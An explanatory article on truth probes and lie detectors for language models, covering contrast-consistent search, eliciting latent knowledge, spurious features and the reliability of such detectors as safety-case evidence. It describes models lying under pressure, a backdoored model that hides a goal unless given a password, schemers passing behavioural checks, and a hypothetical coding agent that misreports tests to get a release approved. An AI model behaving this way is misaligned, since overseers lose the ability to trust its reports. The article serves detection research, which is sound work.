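# Truth probes that track spurious features, and what they are worth as safety-case evidence

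## What are truth probes and lie detectors, and why would a safety case use them?

A language model computes many numbers as it turns a prompt into an answer. A truth probe is a small classifier that takes some of those numbers as input and outputs a score for whether the model represents a statement as true or false. A lie detector tries to identify whether the model is lying when it makes a statement. Black-box lie detectors use only the model's text, while white-box ones, including probes, use its internals. Both are of interest for testing AI systems because testers see what a model writes, which can differ from what it represents internally.

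*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch to training. A model that learns to imitate human text also learns to repeat common misconceptions, and a model rewarded by human raters can learn to give false answers that the raters fail to catch. Both problems come from the training objective, so a larger model will not necessarily avoid them.

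In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) directly measured the gap between what models take to be true and what they say. They asked each model neutrally worded factual questions several times to establish what it took to be true. They then raised the same point in a prompt that gave the model a reason to say something else, such as a request for a press statement. The more capable models of early 2025 tended to get over 70% of the neutral questions right, but none of those shown was explicitly honest under pressure more than 46% of the time.

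Asking twice exposes lies of that sort, but it would not expose a model that can tell when it is being tested and adjusts all its answers accordingly. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, report a common argument that a capable enough schemer, meaning a model that deceives in order to get past safety checks, would be extremely hard to tell from an honest model by its behaviour. If that is right, a clean test record is weak evidence of honesty, because both kinds of model would produce one. FAR.AI's Deception Team (2026), in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, built a harmless, small-scale example of the problem, a model that always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions and convincingly denies having this goal unless the questioner supplies a password.

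A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The writer starts with a main claim, for instance that a coding agent will not sabotage its employer's systems, and breaks it into smaller claims that rest on test results and on assumptions the writer has to defend. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) sketches such an argument for the claim that there is less than a 5% chance that a given model believes it has a goal of copying itself out of its developer's control. Safety-case writers want evidence from a model's internals because a model that behaves well only under test would pass behavioural checks, but its internals might still carry a trace of what it is hiding. The FAR.AI team adds that keeping a false story consistent across many situations probably requires a strong internal representation of the truth, and that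 a simple probe has no goals that the model could use to win its cooperation.

The accuracy a detector needs depends on how it is used. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a "weak hope", that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, from a "strong hope", that they will support high-confidence claims about what a model believes. Moderate accuracy is enough for the weak hope but not for the 5% claim, which depends on the strong hope.

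### From activations to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often thousands of numbers long. These are the activations. A linear probe takes the list h from one layer, multiplies each number by a weight, and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

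Here d is the length of the list and b is a constant. A squashing function usually turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1, which the user can treat as a probability. A threshold then turns that number into a verdict. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far along that direction a given activation lies.

An answer has many tokens, so the designer also has to decide which ones the probe reads. Cooney and colleagues tested two options. The Apollo probe, a deception probe from 2025, averages its score over all the tokens of the answer. For their own probe, the user asks the model whether it just lied, and the probe reads the activations at the single token where the model replies yes or no. Probes can also be nonlinear. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of probe in *Telling FIBS*. The largest is a small neural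 network that reads six layers and every token of the final exchange.

The probe's weights come from either supervised or unsupervised training, neither of which changes the language model itself. In supervised training, someone labels statements as true or false (or answers as lies or honest), and a standard procedure such as logistic regression adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two groups. Unsupervised training uses no labels and searches instead for structure that truth should have. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks for a direction that gives "Yes" and "No" answers to the same question confident, opposite probabilities.

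Early evidence suggests that a model's activations can hold a correct answer that its output lacks. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* describes models fine-tuned to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Linear probes on the middle layers could usually still recover the correct answer. Newer results on models trained to conceal something are much less uniform. Cooney and colleagues found that the Apollo probe performed close to chance on such models. Hollinsworth and colleagues used far more training data and larger probes, and separated lies from honest denials almost perfectly on some of these models.

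### The latent-knowledge problem

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the underlying problem before most of this work began. Suppose a model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show, and a planner searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. To predict the footage correctly, the model may well have to represent the tampering, even though no camera shows it. The problem is how to train the model to report the tampering.

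One plan is to train a "reporter" that takes the predictor's internal state as input and answers questions in plain language. People supply the right answers for situations they understand, and training rewards the reporter for matching them. This training would reward two very different reporters equally. A direct translator would report what the predictor's internal state represents about the situation, while a human simulator would report what a person watching the footage would believe.

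The human simulator and the direct translator give different answers only when the person is wrong. The Alignment Research Center, which first posed the problem, illustrates this in *ELK prize results* with a diamond on a pedestal. Either the diamond is safe, or a thief has taken it and hacked the camera so that the picture is identical. Asked whether the diamond is still there, the human simulator answers yes in both cases, while the direct translator answers yes only when the diamond is there. Adding examples of the theft to the training data would not fix this alone, because a person who sees only the picture would label them wrongly.

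Cleverer training rules also have counterexamples. One idea from the center's contest, which drew 197 proposals, was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the direct translator distinguishes worlds that the human simulator treats as the same. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick a world that fits the footage. Its answers vary a great deal but are no more informative about the diamond.

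A truth probe is a weighted sum, about the simplest reporter one could build. It is too crude to simulate a human observer by itself, but a model trained on human writing may well already represent what most people would believe, and the probe could read that off instead.

### Truth, belief and intent

A detector might track whether a statement is true, whether the model believes it, or whether the model intends to mislead someone. These are easy to confuse because they usually go together. Here, a lie is a statement the model makes while believing it false, whether or not it intends to mislead. Ren and colleagues include that intent in their definition. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about an outcome. Lying and strategic deception can each occur without the other.

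Take a coding agent that reports on whether a piece of software passed its tests:

| What happens | Statement true? | Model believes it? | Intends to mislead? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads the log and reports a pass | No | Yes | No | Honest error |
| The agent plays a boastful character at the user's request and reports a pass it knows did not happen | No | No | No | Lie |
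| To get a release approved, the agent says that every test it ran passed, having skipped the one it expected to fail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Strategic deception without a lie |
| To get a release approved, the agent reports a pass it believes false, but the log was wrong and the software did pass | Yes | No | Yes | Lie and strategic deception |

A perfect detector of false statements would flag the honest error but miss both attempts to get the release approved, and a perfect lie detector would miss the skipped test. Researchers disagree about whether a model playing a part, as in the role-play row, is lying.

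Belief is also the hardest of the three to establish. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: clear evidence earlier in the conversation, the answer it gives once it is no longer under pressure to say otherwise, or training that it could only have done well on by learning the fact. Many training sets avoid the question by using well-known facts, where truth and the model's belief coincide. Such data cannot show whether a probe has learned to follow truth or belief.

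### How to score a detector

Suppose a detector scores ten answers, with higher scores meaning "more likely a lie". The five lies score 0.48, 0.44, 0.41, 0.37 and 0.22. The five honest answers score 0.30, 0.19, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.06.

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest answer. Here the lie scores higher in 24 of the 25 possible pairs (the exception is a lie at 0.22 and an honest answer at 0.30), so the AUROC is 0.96. Guessing gives 0.5, and a figure below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers above lies.

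AUROC measures ranking alone, and a working detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it raises a flag. The false positive rate is the share of honest answers it then flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it lets pass. On the same ten answers:

| Threshold | Lies caught | Honest answers flagged | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
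|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 0.35 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.60 |

If the designer had set the threshold at 0.50 using earlier data, where lies happened to score higher, this detector would still rank answers almost perfectly but catch no lies. Something close to this happened when Cooney and colleagues set the Apollo probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests, then ran it on models they had trained to lie. Its AUROC was 0.75, so its scores still carried information about which answers were lies, but its balanced accuracy at that threshold was 0.52, barely better than chance.

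Moving the threshold afterwards is easy on a test set but much harder in use, because nobody has a set of known lies from the monitored model to tune it on. Also, at a false positive rate of 1%, a detector checking a million honest answers flags 10,000 of them, which may far outnumber the few real lies. For a safety case, the share of lies caught at a low false positive rate, with the threshold fixed in advance, is therefore usually more useful than the AUROC.

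### Salient and spurious features

All these figures measure performance on particular data, and a classifier can do well on that data for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an image classifier that seems to recognise cows but fails when the cow is not on grass. Most of the cows in its training photographs stood in fields, so detecting grass worked nearly as well as detecting cows.

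Grass here is a spurious feature, meaning that it matches the right answer in the data used to build or test the classifier, but not in general. It is probably also a salient feature, one that accounts for much of the variation between the pictures, since a green field can fill most of a frame. A feature can be salient without being spurious. For example, overall brightness might vary enormously between photographs and have nothing to do with cows. For a probe, a salient feature is a property of the text that accounts for much of the variation in the activations, and a spurious feature is a property that matches truth or lying only in the data at hand.

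More test data from the same source will not reveal the mistake. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with 1% from the other. The network reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third. Ranking the images from the original two systems by hospital system alone gave 0.861. Other networks they trained identified which hospital system an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia network could have used the hospital system as a shortcut.

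Lie detectors can also rely on shortcuts. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, suspected that some probes were tracking whether an answer followed instructions, because honest answers in the usual training data also tend to follow them. They wrote questions that separate honesty from obedience. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, a model might give "(13)", which is correct but disobedient, or "[11]", which is wrong but obedient. They built similar tests to check whether probes were tracking how likely the model was to produce an answer, or whether the answer agreed with the beliefs of a character the model was playing. Each of the eight earlier probes they examined failed at least one of the three tests.

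Unsupervised methods have the same problem in another form, because they have no labels to identify the feature that matters. Burns and colleagues note that the two halves of a contrast pair differ in two salient ways, in whether they end in "Yes" or "No" and in whether they are true or false. A method that looks only for whatever separates the halves could find either difference.

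## How does contrast-consistent search look for what a model knows?

Burns and colleagues wanted a truth probe that did not depend on people knowing the right answers. Instead of labels, CCS uses the fact that "Yes" and "No" cannot both be the right answer to a clear question.

### The procedure

The researcher starts with a list of yes-no questions and writes two texts for each, x+, which ends in "Yes", and x−, which ends in "No". Other pairs of answers also work if they exclude each other. For a film review, both texts might contain the review and a question about its sentiment, with one ending in "positive" and the other in "negative". The model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations at the last token, by default in the last layer.

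The two groups also differ in their final word, so a probe that only detected "Yes" could give every x+ a probability near 1 and every x− a probability near 0. Its answers would be confident and opposite, as CCS requires, but would carry no information about the questions. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations by subtracting the average of all the x+ activations from each x+ activation, and the average of all the x− activations from each x− activation. This removes whatever all the "Yes" texts have in common.

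The difference between true and false texts remains after the subtraction because "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others, but its size depends on the mix. Suppose some direction in the activations has the value 1 for true texts and −1 for false ones. If "Yes" is right half the time, both group averages are 0 and the subtraction changes nothing. If "Yes" is right 90% of the time, the averages are 0.8 and −0.8, and the values in a typical pair shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.2 and −0.2. Angsten and Hays (2023) point out in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* that all the original experiments used balanced data, and they found that imbalance can make CCS fail. Balancing a dataset usually requires knowing the answers, so the method depends on labels a little more than it appears to.

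The probe is the usual weighted sum, with a sigmoid, written σ, as its squashing function:

p(x) = σ(θ · h(x) + b)

Here h(x) is the list of normalised activations, θ holds the weights and b is a constant. Training looks for the θ and b that minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

[p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]² + min{p(x+), p(x−)}²

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The confidence term, on the right, is small only when at least one of them is close to 0. Training can produce different probes depending on its random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues ran it ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss.

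A trained probe gives two estimates of the chance that the answer is "Yes", namely p(x+) and 1 − p(x−). These need not agree exactly, so CCS averages them. A few cases show how the loss behaves:

| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Averaged prediction for "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
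| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Without the confidence term, the evasive answer of 0.5 and 0.5 would be perfect. Without the consistency term, so would calling both texts false.

The top two rows have the same loss and opposite predictions. The loss does not distinguish a probe whose high scores mean "true" from one whose high scores mean "false", so which meaning applies has to be decided another way. Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. This uses only one bit of information from the labels, but it also means no probe can score below 50%.

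They also described a way to determine the sign without labels. If two statements fall at opposite ends, one is true and the other false, so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The end where the joint statement falls is the "false" end, provided the model can evaluate the combination. Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang (2023), in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, used this kind of logic to make CCS fully unsupervised.

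### Why truth was supposed to stand out

All this depends on an assumption about what else a model represents. A text's topic or writing style stays much the same whether it ends in "Yes" or "No", while its truth has to flip. Burns and colleagues reasoned that few other features would have this structure, so that a direction satisfying it would probably have something to do with truth. They also expected models to represent truth in the first place, because it is useful for many tasks. (Later proofs and experiments showed that many other features can satisfy the same conditions.)

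The method requires the model to evaluate the statement as it processes the text; being able to work out the answer is not enough. The result must also lie along a direction that a linear probe can find. Burns and colleagues said it was unclear when these conditions hold.

### What the original experiments found

The experiments covered six language models and ten datasets, with tasks ranging from classifying reviews to common-sense reasoning. The researchers used 1,000 examples from most datasets, 60% for training and 40% for testing, and phrased each task in about nine different ways. They compared CCS with the model's "zero-shot" answers, the ones it gave the higher probability. They calibrated these answers by shifting the threshold until the two options came up equally often. They also trained a supervised probe on the same activations as a ceiling for CCS's performance.

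The averages leave out one model, T0, which had already trained on nine of the ten datasets. Accuracy for the other five was:

| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-J | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

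T5 accounts for more than half of the headline gain of 4 percentage points, and without T5 the average gain would be under 2 points. CCS's accuracy also varied less with wording, with a standard deviation across phrasings of 3.2 points, compared with 6.1 for zero-shot answers.

For detecting lies, it matters more whether CCS can be right when the model's output is wrong. Burns and colleagues tried to test this by putting a series of absurd answers before each question, including one that placed the 1992 Olympics on the moon. The zero-shot accuracy of UnifiedQA, a model tuned to answer questions, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS seems to have found knowledge that UnifiedQA's answers didn't reflect, but most of the other models' answers barely suffered, so they provided little test of this. Correct answers in the prefix had a similar effect, so the strangeness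 of the prompt may have hurt UnifiedQA more than any tendency to imitate falsehoods did. When the probe instead read activations from UnifiedQA's decoder, the half of the model that writes the answer, CCS fell from 81.0% to 73.5%. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that were actively lying.

DeBERTa, a model trained to fill in hidden words, provides a cleaner example. The researchers gave it product reviews with no words hidden and put the sentiment label in the middle of the text, so that its output at the last token should have had little to do with sentiment. Predictions based on that output were right 71.6% of the time, while CCS was right 93.7% of the time. At least in this case, the activations contained far more usable information about sentiment than the output.

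CCS needed little data and sometimes did well with a single contrast pair, although results varied a lot between datasets. For this test, the researchers trained on the phrasing with the best zero-shot accuracy, and choosing it required labels. Probes also transferred between tasks. Those trained on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, about the same as probes trained on each dataset separately.

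Burns and colleagues then dropped the CCS loss. They took the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair, h(x+) − h(x−), and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. Classifying by that direction was 70.1% accurate. A clustering method, which looked for a direction along which the differences form two tight groups, was 70.2% accurate. They took this as a sign that truth is a salient feature of the activations and therefore easy to find.

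### How much work does the loss do?

PCA and clustering contain no explicit rule about negation, yet they reached more than 98% of CCS's accuracy. CCS's accuracy may therefore have come mostly from the contrast pairs, with the logic in its loss adding little.

PCA is not quite as ignorant of logic as it seems, though. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, set out a decomposition that they credit to Nora Belrose and colleagues. Write z+ and z− for the positions of a pair's two texts along some direction. Normalisation makes both average out to zero, so the variance of their difference is:

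mean of (z+ − z−)² = mean of (z+)² + mean of (z−)² − 2 × mean of (z+ × z−)

PCA chooses the direction that makes this quantity as large as possible. The two squared terms grow as texts move away from zero, which resembles confidence, and the last term adds to the total when the members of a pair fall on opposite sides, which resembles consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore rewards much the same properties as CCS, which explains the similar scores and means that the special loss was not needed to get them.

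In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) tested alternative losses on three models and five datasets. They first simplified the CCS decision rule. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when p(x+) is larger than p(x−). Because the sigmoid is increasing and b is the same for both texts, this happens exactly when θ · (h(x+) − h(x−)) is above 0. So CCS, like PCA, uses only the difference h(x+) − h(x−) when it answers a question.

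Their main alternative loss rewards a direction for separating the members of each pair and penalises it when their midpoint is far from zero. A setting between 0 and 1 controls the balance, and at 0 the method reduces to PCA. Average accuracy was 71.1% for CCS, 73.1% for PCA and 75.6% for the new loss, though the researchers used labels to choose its setting. Untrained probes with random weights got 63.9%, and supervised probes got 86.7%. On GPT-Neo, the only model in the comparison that simply predicts the next word, CCS scored 55.1%, slightly worse than the random probes. Fry and colleagues concluded that the exact loss is not essential and that the method succeeds because of the pairs.

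They also advised against treating CCS outputs as probabilities. On one set of yes-no questions, a probe on UnifiedQA's encoder, the half that reads the input, gave confident scores but was right only 52.3% of the time. A probe on the decoder gave scores bunched around 0.5 but was right 97.8% of the time.

Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, had already shown that random probes averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because each probe was scored with whichever sign did better on the test set. Comparing CCS with a 50% baseline therefore makes it look better than it is. In a reply to the post, Burns accepted the new baseline but noted that going from 75% to 95% still removes four-fifths of the errors. Roger also found that a single CCS probe trained on all the datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each, which counts in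 the method's favour.

It is less clear whether that probe found the model's view of what is true. Roger trained CCS repeatedly, making each new direction perpendicular to all the earlier ones, and average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, the second probe scored 91%, compared with 92% for the first. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like directions and that it could be difficult to pick out the model's beliefs among them. Burns suspected that the probes were mostly making the same distinction. For example, if all true statements sat at the point (1, 1, …, 1) and all false ones at (−1, −1, …, −1), every coordinate would separate them perfectly, and all these perpendicular probes would agree. Consistent with this explanation, Roger also found that removing the single direction joining the average true text to the average false one cut accuracy to about 50%.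 Burns's explanation seems more natural for these datasets, but we can't tell from high accuracy on ordinary questions whether the 20 probes would still agree on a question where the truth and common opinion differ.

Roger's measurements of the loss undermine the original rationale more, because they show that probes can be accurate on new questions without having the logical property that was supposed to identify truth. A probe that gives every text a score of 0.4 has a loss of 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. On new questions, trained CCS probes sometimes had a higher loss than this but still classified accurately. They often rated both "Yes" and "No" as true, or both as false, and got the answer right because the correct one had the higher score. Burns replied that he cared mainly about accuracy and thought of CCS as a way of clustering answers.

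Schouten and Bloem later tested the two terms of the loss separately on Llama 2, a 2023 model. On five datasets where CCS worked well, accuracy stayed between 81% and 100% without the consistency term but fell to between 60% and 70% without the confidence term. The confidence term was supposed only to rule out the evasive answer, but accuracy did not recover when they blocked that answer by other means. They found that the term also pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. Without it, training can settle on a direction with almost no variation, where the two halves of a pair cancel out simply because both are close to zero.

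In the same experiments, PCA did poorly when the probe read the full stop after the answer instead of the answer itself. Its accuracy dropped to between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS stayed above 90%. The direction that separated true from false was no longer the one with the most variation, but ranked second or fourth. Schouten and Bloem recovered the accuracy with a formula that finds directions where the two halves of a pair cancel out *relative* to how much the activations vary. It roughly matched CCS wherever CCS was reliable, and needed no random starting point. Consistency can therefore help, but less often than the original results suggested. The formula also ranks directions by how strongly the pairs contrast along them, and CCS was erratic on the datasets where no single direction stood out.

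## Why does unsupervised search find features other than truth?

Burns and colleagues expected CCS to find truth because few other features of a text should flip when its ending changes from "Yes" to "No". Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that every property of a question has a matching feature that flips in this way, so the CCS loss cannot single out truth. They also trained probes that detected random words or someone else's opinion instead of the right answer.

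### Two theorems about the loss

Any property that a question either has or lacks can define a probe. The property could be that the right answer is "Yes", that the question mentions an animal, or that a coin the researcher flipped for that question came up heads. Let h = 1 if the question has the property and h = 0 if it doesn't. The probe gives the "Yes" text the probability p(x+) = h and the "No" text the probability p(x−) = 1 − h.

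Substituting p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h into the consistency term of the loss, [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]², gives [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The confidence term, min{p(x+), p(x−)}², becomes min{h, 1 − h}², which is also 0 because h is either 0 or 1. The total loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value. The averaged prediction is [h + (1 − (1 − h))]/2 = h, so the probe answers "Yes" exactly when the question has the property, which completes the proof of the first theorem.

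Here is the probe for "mentions an animal":

| Question | Right answer | p(x+) | p(x−) | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are dogs reptiles? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The probe gets two of the three questions wrong but still has a perfect loss. For n questions, there are 2ⁿ ways to assign yes and no answers, and each has a probe with a perfect loss.

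Burns and colleagues were right that a question's topic stays the same in both halves of a pair, but a feature can combine the topic with the final word. For example, exactly one text in every pair either ends in "Yes" and mentions an animal, or ends in "No" and doesn't. Truth has the same form, because a text is true if it ends in "Yes" and the right answer is yes, or if it ends in "No" and the right answer is no. The loss therefore doesn't favor truth over the animal feature.

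The second theorem covers real probes, whose probabilities are never exactly 0 or 1 because a sigmoid doesn't output those values. For any probe and any list of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the one on the list, replacing each of its two probabilities p with 1 − p reverses the answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, and the consistency term stays at 0.01.

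The second theorem requires a small change to the loss. The original confidence term is small only when one of the probabilities is near 0, so it is 0.04 for the first of these pairs and 0.01 for the second. Farquhar and colleagues replaced it with a version that is also small when one of the probabilities is near 1, which gives 0.01 for both pairs. They used the modified loss in all their experiments.

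The two theorems remove the principled reason for expecting CCS to find truth in particular, but they do not show that it will fail in practice. They prove that probes for arbitrary properties exist, but a linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of activations, and for most of these properties there may be no suitable weighted sum. Even where a suitable linear probe exists, the theorems do not show that training would find it. Which feature CCS finds depends on what the model represents most prominently, how the researcher words the prompt and how the training procedure searches. Farquhar and colleagues know of no robust argument that any of these favours truth.

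### How a linear probe can learn a distractor

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how a random word such as "Banana" can mislead a CCS probe even when the researcher adds it to both halves of a pair. CCS should reject a probe that simply detects "Banana", because that probe would give both halves the same probability and have a high consistency loss.

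Suppose a set of film reviews asks for the sentiment, and that each text ends with an answer word followed by a random word. Half the pairs get "Banana" and half get "Shed". Code each word as 1 or −1 and multiply the two codes:

| End of the text | Answer word | Random word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| negative. Banana | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| positive. Shed | 1 | −1 | −1 |
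| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Normalisation removes the answer word, which has the same value in all the "positive" texts and in all the "negative" ones. The random word remains, but it does not differ within a pair. Their product also remains, because it averages to 0 in each group, and it takes opposite values in the two halves of every pair. A probe that follows the product can therefore satisfy both terms of the loss. Its answer depends on the difference between the halves, which is 2 for every "Banana" pair and −2 for every "Shed" pair, so it classifies pairs by their random word.

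A linear probe cannot multiply two features, so this can happen only if the model already represents their product along a separate direction. Laurito and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models do represent such products (in logical terms, the "exclusive or" of two features). For example, a model that judges whether "negative" is the right label for a review has to combine the label with the review's sentiment in this way. When the model represents both truth and the product, CCS and PCA tend to pick whichever varies more.

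### What the probes learned in practice

Farquhar and colleagues ran five experiments on three language models: the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, T5, and a version of T5 tuned to follow instructions. They compared CCS with PCA and with k-means, which sorts the differences between the halves of each pair into two clusters. For each setting, they trained 50 CCS probes from different random starting weights and reported the results of all of them, not only the one with the lowest loss.

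The first experiment used the words "Banana" and "Shed", as described above. With ordinary prompts, all three methods classified the sentiment of film reviews well from Chinchilla's activations. When the random words were added, their accuracy on sentiment fell to chance (50%). Instead, PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, and a substantial number of the CCS probes did so perfectly.

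The random words did not always mislead the unsupervised methods. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the right answer was more prominent in Chinchilla's activations than the random word, and PCA and k-means still found it. CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the random word. The random words also had less effect on the results for the instruction-tuned T5. On the untuned T5, all the unsupervised methods performed at chance on the topic task, although a supervised probe could solve it. So activations can contain a usable direction that is not prominent enough for an unsupervised method to find.

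The second experiment used a more natural feature than the word "Banana". The prompt introduced a character called Alice and, after each review, gave her randomly chosen opinion of it, positive or negative. The unsupervised methods then mostly predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion was enough for Chinchilla and T5, but the researchers had to repeat it about five times to get a clear effect in the instruction-tuned T5.

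Farquhar and colleagues caution against concluding that the probes had found the model's representation of what Alice believes. If Alice "thinks it is positive", the text ending in "positive" repeats her word and the text ending in "negative" doesn't, so a probe that detected only whether the two words match would give exactly the same results. The test is also a little unfair, since the prompt includes a statement that everyone copies Alice's answers, followed by a request for one more answer. Predicting that the next speaker will copy her too would be a correct reading of that prompt. Either way, the probes missed the sentiment, but this experiment cannot show whether they had found a simulated person's beliefs.

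In the third experiment, the prompt no longer contained a word for the probes to match. It gave three worked examples in which Alice chose the topic of a text. She was right about an album but deliberately wrong about two companies, because she disliked capitalism. A new text followed, without Alice's answer. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave the wrong answer when this text was about a company, as Alice had, but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means kept giving the right answer. Accuracy stayed high throughout on the instruction-tuned T5. On the untuned T5, the probes seemed mostly to have learned whether a text was about a company, even when Alice was honest.

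Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on smaller models. On Mistral-7B, a model with about a tenth as many parameters as Chinchilla, none of their CCS probes adopted Alice's view, and PCA was right on every company text. They think the smaller model probably does not represent her bias strongly enough. Their results also contain a point in favour of unsupervised probes. Mistral's own answers did follow Alice, with accuracy on company texts falling from 96% to 39%, so the probes were recovering a correct answer that the output no longer gave. (The prompt asked what Alice would say, so these outputs were not lies.)

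Farquhar and colleagues ran their fourth experiment without a planted distractor. They tried three prompts that a researcher might plausibly choose on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The plain prompt asked only whether an answer was true or false. The second added an instruction to interpret the question literally and avoid common myths, and the third attributed that instruction to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the two T5 models.

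Laurito and colleagues found TruthfulQA too ambiguous and its results too noisy to support a conclusion, so they repeated the test on CommonClaim, another collection of true and false statements. On Mistral-7B, PCA's accuracy was 66% with the plain prompt and 79% with each of the other two. CCS's accuracy was also 66% with the plain prompt, and 73% and 76% with the others. A supervised probe scored 81% with all three, so the information was equally available under every wording and only its prominence changed. A researcher without labels would have no principled way to choose among the prompts.

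The fifth experiment compared the predictions of CCS and PCA. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Farquhar and colleagues took this as evidence that the consistency rule contributes little. This is the weakest of the five results. Two methods can agree because the same questions are easy for both, and PCA on contrast pairs also selects for a form of consistency, as the decomposition credited to Belrose shows.

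### Could a better method still pick out truth?

Even if CCS finds several truth-like features, researchers could try to sort through them. Burns has suggested that a model will probably represent only a few, such as what people would say and what the model itself believes, so researchers could list them all and identify the right one. If those two were the only candidates, questions that no human can answer might be enough to tell them apart, because the feature for human opinion should indicate uncertainty while the feature for the model's belief should indicate confidence.

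Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and all of these beliefs would satisfy the same consistency rules. The test on unanswerable questions would not rule out a simulated expert who is confident and wrong. Neither side has counted the features, though, and the experiments with Alice don't settle the question because of the problem with matching words. They do show that a sentence in the prompt can add a strong new candidate, so a list made with one set of prompts may be incomplete for another.

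Laurito and colleagues tried to remove the distractors before training the probe. Their method, cluster normalisation, first averages the two activations in each contrast pair. The average should keep what the two halves share, such as "Banana", and lose what differs between them, such as truth. A clustering algorithm then groups pairs with similar averages, and the method normalises each group separately. In the group of "Banana" pairs, the product of the random word and the answer word has the same value in every "positive" text, so subtracting the group's average over "positive" texts removes it.

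These were the accuracies on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Distractor | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

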